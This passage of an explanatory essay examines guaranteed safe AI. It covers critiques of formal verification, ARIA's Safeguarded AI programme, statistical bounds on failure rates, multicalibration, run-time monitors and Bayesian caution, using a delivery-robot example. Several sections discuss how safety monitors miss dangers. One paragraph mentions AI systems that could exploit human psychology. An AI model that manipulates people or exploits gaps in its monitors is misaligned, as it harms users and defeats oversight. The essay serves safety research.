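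Critics doubt that any of this will make world models trustworthy enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach moves the problem instead of solving it, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why. The robot example supports both sides. A person who thinks about threats is most likely to suspect a problem in the yards, but a formal model is needed to work out that a 10% failure rate in a fifth of the steps makes two trips in three fail.

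Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues more broadly that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. He points out that engineers formally verified the Perseverance Mars rover's onboard software, but only against internal bugs. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson expects AI safety proofs to have the same limits, and to cover at best rough approximations of the world over short periods. The (1 − ε)^n bound partly supports his claim about short periods. He also doubts that anyone could gather the data to start a detailed simulation of a human being. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

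Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed the goal, because a safety specification can allow a small probability of harm and doesn't require proof of a zero failure rate. The correction is fair but does not remove the doubt about world models, since the robot's certificate allowed a 5% risk and the true risk was 64%.

Another reader objected that Dickson had attacked harder problems than the ones proposed. The position paper suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. But it also describes a hypothetical AI that would use a model of how molecular structure relates to disease to verify that the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson's criticism applies to the second proposal but not the first.

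Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the general objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their replies is that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is weaker support than it seems, because an AI can act successfully most of the time with a good model of common situations, but bounding a small risk takes a good model of rare ones. For example, a robot that fails once in 1,000 steps is competent whether or not anyone knows that all its failures happen in the dark. An AI's model could also be accurate without people being able to check it.

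Their other reply is more convincing. Every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down where others can challenge them. A company that tests its robot for a year and declares it safe also assumes that next year's routes will resemble this year's, but that assumption doesn't appear in the test score.

### ARIA's change of course

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, and its original aim, set out in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified gatekeeper.

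The programme has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so paying a team to develop specialised AI for the project no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA cancelled that part while it was still choosing a team. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that the £18 million set aside for that part went to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. She adds that an early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

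ARIA is offering £20 million, according to its *Funding opportunities* page, for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Other teams will then try to break the software. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy grids, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and the plan keeps run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence.

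ARIA cites urgency and promise as its reasons for starting with software. Starting there also avoids most of the difficulty of calibrating world models, though ARIA doesn't give that as a reason. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof about a program needs no learned estimate of what each instruction will do. It still needs assumptions about the hardware and about what an attacker can do. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Faster proof search doesn't provide more data for calibrating a world model, such as observations of robots in unlit yards.

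### What it costs to measure one regime

The most direct way to repair the robot's certificate is to measure its failure rate in yards. If n independent trials there produce no failures, the highest failure rate r still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)^n = 0.05,

which gives r ≈ 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 steps in unlit yards without a failure. If engineers simply record whatever the robot does, and yards make up 1% of its steps, they need a log of about 300,000 steps.

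A total of 3,000 steps in yards is enough only if none of them fails. With one failure, the same bound takes about 4,700. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 steps without a failure. Checking more regimes takes more trials, mainly because each regime needs its own. For 100 regimes, making all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence raises the requirement from 3,000 trials in each to about 7,600, or 760,000 in all.

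Rarer regimes and stricter limits quickly make the measurement impractical. Checking a limit of one in a million would take three million trials in the regime, or 300 million logged steps if the regime makes up 1% of the log. Engineers can shorten the wait by staging trials in yards, but then they have to argue that the staged trials resemble real ones. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 steps from one evening in one yard don't count as 3,000 trials.

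Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar calculation to illustrate what testing can achieve. They write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions. This slightly overstates what the test shows, because a car with exactly that failure rate would pass 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below three in a million miles. They add that their bound could stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive as they get used to autonomous cars.

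### Why no method can cover every case

Since any regime can contain a smaller and more dangerous one, the ideal guarantee would hold for each individual situation. Data alone can't provide one. Suppose 10% of steps in yards end in failure and no two steps are exactly alike. Every step might have a 10% risk, or a tenth of the steps might be certain to fail because of some detail in the scene. The data would look the same either way, because each exact situation occurs only once.

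*The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for conformal prediction sets, which guarantee coverage only on average. Earlier work had shown that when inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees the same coverage at every input, whatever the data distribution, must have prediction ranges for a numerical outcome that are infinitely wide on average at almost every input. For an outcome that is either "safe" or "unsafe", the equivalent would be a set containing both, which is useless.

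Barber and colleagues ask whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve it is to demand an average coverage of 1 − αδ. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 1%, this means an average coverage of 99.9%. Only 0.1% of all cases are then misses, so even if they all fall in one group of 1%, that group's miss rate is 10%. This is the p/m bound used in reverse. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data, so the prediction sets must be about as large as those with 99.9% average coverage.

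The impossibility holds only when the guarantee must cover every group. Better guarantees are possible if engineers name a limited collection of groups in advance or assume that similar situations carry similar risks. Any useful guarantee more specific than an average therefore relies on a choice or assumption of this kind.

### Calibrating the model on chosen regimes

If the list of groups for multicalibration includes unlit yards and the log contains enough steps in them, the repair algorithm will raise the prediction there from 0.1% to about 10% and lower it to about zero elsewhere. The verifier will then calculate a risk of 64% for the new policy and reject it.

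Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Adaptability*, show how far this protection extends. Let f(x) be the model's prediction in situation x and y be 1 if a failure occurs and 0 if not. Under the new policy, the model's average prediction differs from the true failure rate by

the average over the log of w(x) × (y − f(x)),

where w(x) is again how many times more often the policy meets situation x. For the uncorrected robot, this is 1.9 percentage points, the difference between 2% and 0.1%. Statisticians normally deal with such a shift by estimating w for one new population and reweighting the old data to match it, which they have to repeat for every new population. Kim and colleagues prove that a single multicalibrated model can do nearly as well for many populations at once, without labelled outcomes from any of them. It works for every shift whose weights w can be closely approximated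 within the collection used for multicalibration.

Engineers could therefore calibrate a model once and then verify many policies against it. But the theorem assumes that the same recorded situation carries the same risk before and after the shift. This assumption fails if the danger depends on something the log doesn't record, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. The theorem also doesn't cover situations that never occurred in the log.

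Two further limits matter for planning. First, the result concerns average risk, so a policy that always crosses the worst corner of each yard could still fail more often than the model predicts, unless such corners are also on the list. Second, a verifier needs predictions of where the robot will go next as well as whether it will fail. A world model with thousands of possible next states has too many outcomes for full multicalibration, so engineers would have to merge them into a few that matter for safety. The main burden is collecting data, since each regime needs thousands of trials.

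### Replacing probabilities with ranges

Ranges let a verifier allow for rates that engineers have measured poorly. Suppose the log has 20,000 steps, including 200 in unlit yards, and the robot failed on 20 of those 200. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate in yards is about 6% to 15%. If failures elsewhere are negligible, the verifier calculates that the new policy has a 45% to 78% chance of failing within 50 steps. This range is wide, but it contains the true figure of 64%, and even its low end is a clear reason to reject the policy.

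This works only if the engineers treat yards as a separate regime. If they calculate one range from all 20,000 steps, its upper end is about 0.15%, and the verifier's highest estimate over 50 steps is only about 7%.

However, the verifier will reject safe plans when data are scarce. If the robot had made 200 steps in yards without a failure, the true failure rate there could still be as high as 1.5%. The new policy's risk over 50 steps could then be 14%, so the verifier would reject it under a 5% limit even if yards were perfectly safe.

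Describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities, without probabilities, makes the same difficulty worse. If the set allows a pedestrian to do anything, a verifier can never prove that it is safe to drive past one. Engineers can exclude some actions, such as leaping in front of a car, but they have to base these limits on how people have behaved so far, and people may behave differently at night, in a crowd or around a robot.

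The problem is worst for AI systems that influence people by talking to them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the position paper, proposes using the approach for AI systems that might be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. A reader commenting on the reply asks how anyone could construct a set of human reactions that is certain to include the real ones. A set of all possible reactions would include them, but also complying with whatever the AI suggests, so the verifier could approve almost nothing.

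### Guaranteeing only the monitored conditions

Engineers could also limit the certificate to well-lit places, and add a monitor that detects darkness and a backup system that takes over in the dark. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for autonomous cars, which can't simply switch off in traffic. The backup would have to meet fewer safety requirements, and its world model would make weaker assumptions.

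The monitor's errors then become part of the risk. If the new policy would take the robot into yards on 20% of its steps and the monitor misses 5% of those, the robot continues unprotected on 1% of all steps. With a 10% failure rate in yards, it fails on 0.1% of all steps, so its risk over 50 steps is back to the 4.9% the verifier first calculated. This assumes the backup never fails. If it fails on 1% of the steps it controls, the risk over 50 steps rises to about 13%.

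A monitor for a known condition is much easier to test than the robot's safety in that condition. Showing that the monitor misses at most 5% of dark scenes takes 59 independent dark scenes without a miss, while showing that the robot fails on at most 0.1% of steps takes 3,000 steps without a failure. The monitor test can also use photographs, which puts no one at risk. However, misses may cluster, because a monitor that classifies a yard with one bright window as well lit will probably keep doing so until the robot leaves.

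A guarantee that holds only under certain conditions, such as good lighting, is useful only when a monitor checks that those conditions hold. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee.

The approach fails when nobody thought to monitor the danger. A general alarm for unfamiliar situations may not help, since ensemble disagreement barely changed in the slippery zone. Wang and colleagues point out that parts of a system that share data and internal representations can fail together. A monitor that relies on the world model's summary of a camera image will miss whatever the summary leaves out. A monitor that reacts to prediction errors helps only if the first errors are harmless, such as a wheel slipping slightly.

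Recognising a condition isn't always enough, either. Zou notes that a vehicle that detects worsening visibility must also determine what this means for safe driving. It may need to slow down, stop or hand over control, and each choice has its own risks. A certificate that covers only daylight also makes a delivery robot less useful, because a robot that has to stop at dusk can't make evening deliveries.

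### Caution over many models

Dalrymple and colleagues observe that learned models tend to be confidently wrong in novel situations. They argue that Bayesian reasoning solves this problem in theory. A Bayesian system gives every theory of the world a prior weight, rather than choosing one theory, and then raises or lowers each weight according to how well the theory predicts the data.

Suppose two theories agree about well-lit places but differ about yards, where the failure rate is 0.1% per step under the "harmless" theory and 10% under the "dangerous" one. Their prior weights are 90% and 10%. After 20 steps in yards without a failure, the dangerous theory's weight falls to 1.4%, and the weighted average risk is 0.23% per step. If the dangerous theory is true, that average is more than 40 times too low.

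Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose relying on the most alarming theory that is still plausible instead of averaging over theories. Their reasoning rests partly on the fact that, whichever theory is true, 1 divided by its weight does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is therefore at most δ. If the system keeps every theory above that threshold and assumes the worst risk that any of them predicts, then with probability at least 1 − δ it will not underestimate the true risk. The data don't have to be independent, so the result can hold for an agent whose own actions change what it sees.

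With a δ of 5% in the example, the dangerous theory's prior weight of 10% gives a threshold of 0.5% if that theory is true. The system assumes a 10% risk in yards until the robot has made 30 steps there without a failure, then drops the dangerous theory. If that theory were true, the robot would have only a 4% chance of making those 30 steps without a failure. The method needs little data here because it only has to rule out a failure rate of 10%. Ruling out a theory with a failure rate of 0.2% would take far longer, much as the 3/n rule implies.

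The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior weight that is not too small. If none of the theories includes an effect of lighting, more data will only make the system more confident in a wrong one. Considering very many theories makes it more likely that the true one is included, but its prior weight will then be tiny, so the threshold must be tiny too. Some theory that predicts harm will then nearly always pass the threshold, and the system will refuse to do anything new.

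Exact Bayesian calculation is also usually impossible for realistic sets of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the theories' weights, or using sampling methods that become more accurate with more computation. But more computation only brings the result closer to the correct weights for the given theories and data, and can't add a missing theory. A neural estimate of the weights may also be overconfident, as the cyclone ensemble was about Hurricane Lee.

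Delgrange describes a related rule for learning robots, called safe policy improvement. The robot keeps a set of world models that fit its data, and changes its policy only if the new policy is certified to be an improvement under all of them. If the set included both the theory that the yards are harmless and the theory that they are dangerous, the robot would stay out of them. Delgrange acknowledges that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments. They also leave the robot dependent on others for evidence about places it avoids. Someone has to take it through the yards, perhaps slowly and with a person ready to stop it, and its failure rate on those trips may differ from its rate when it travels alone.
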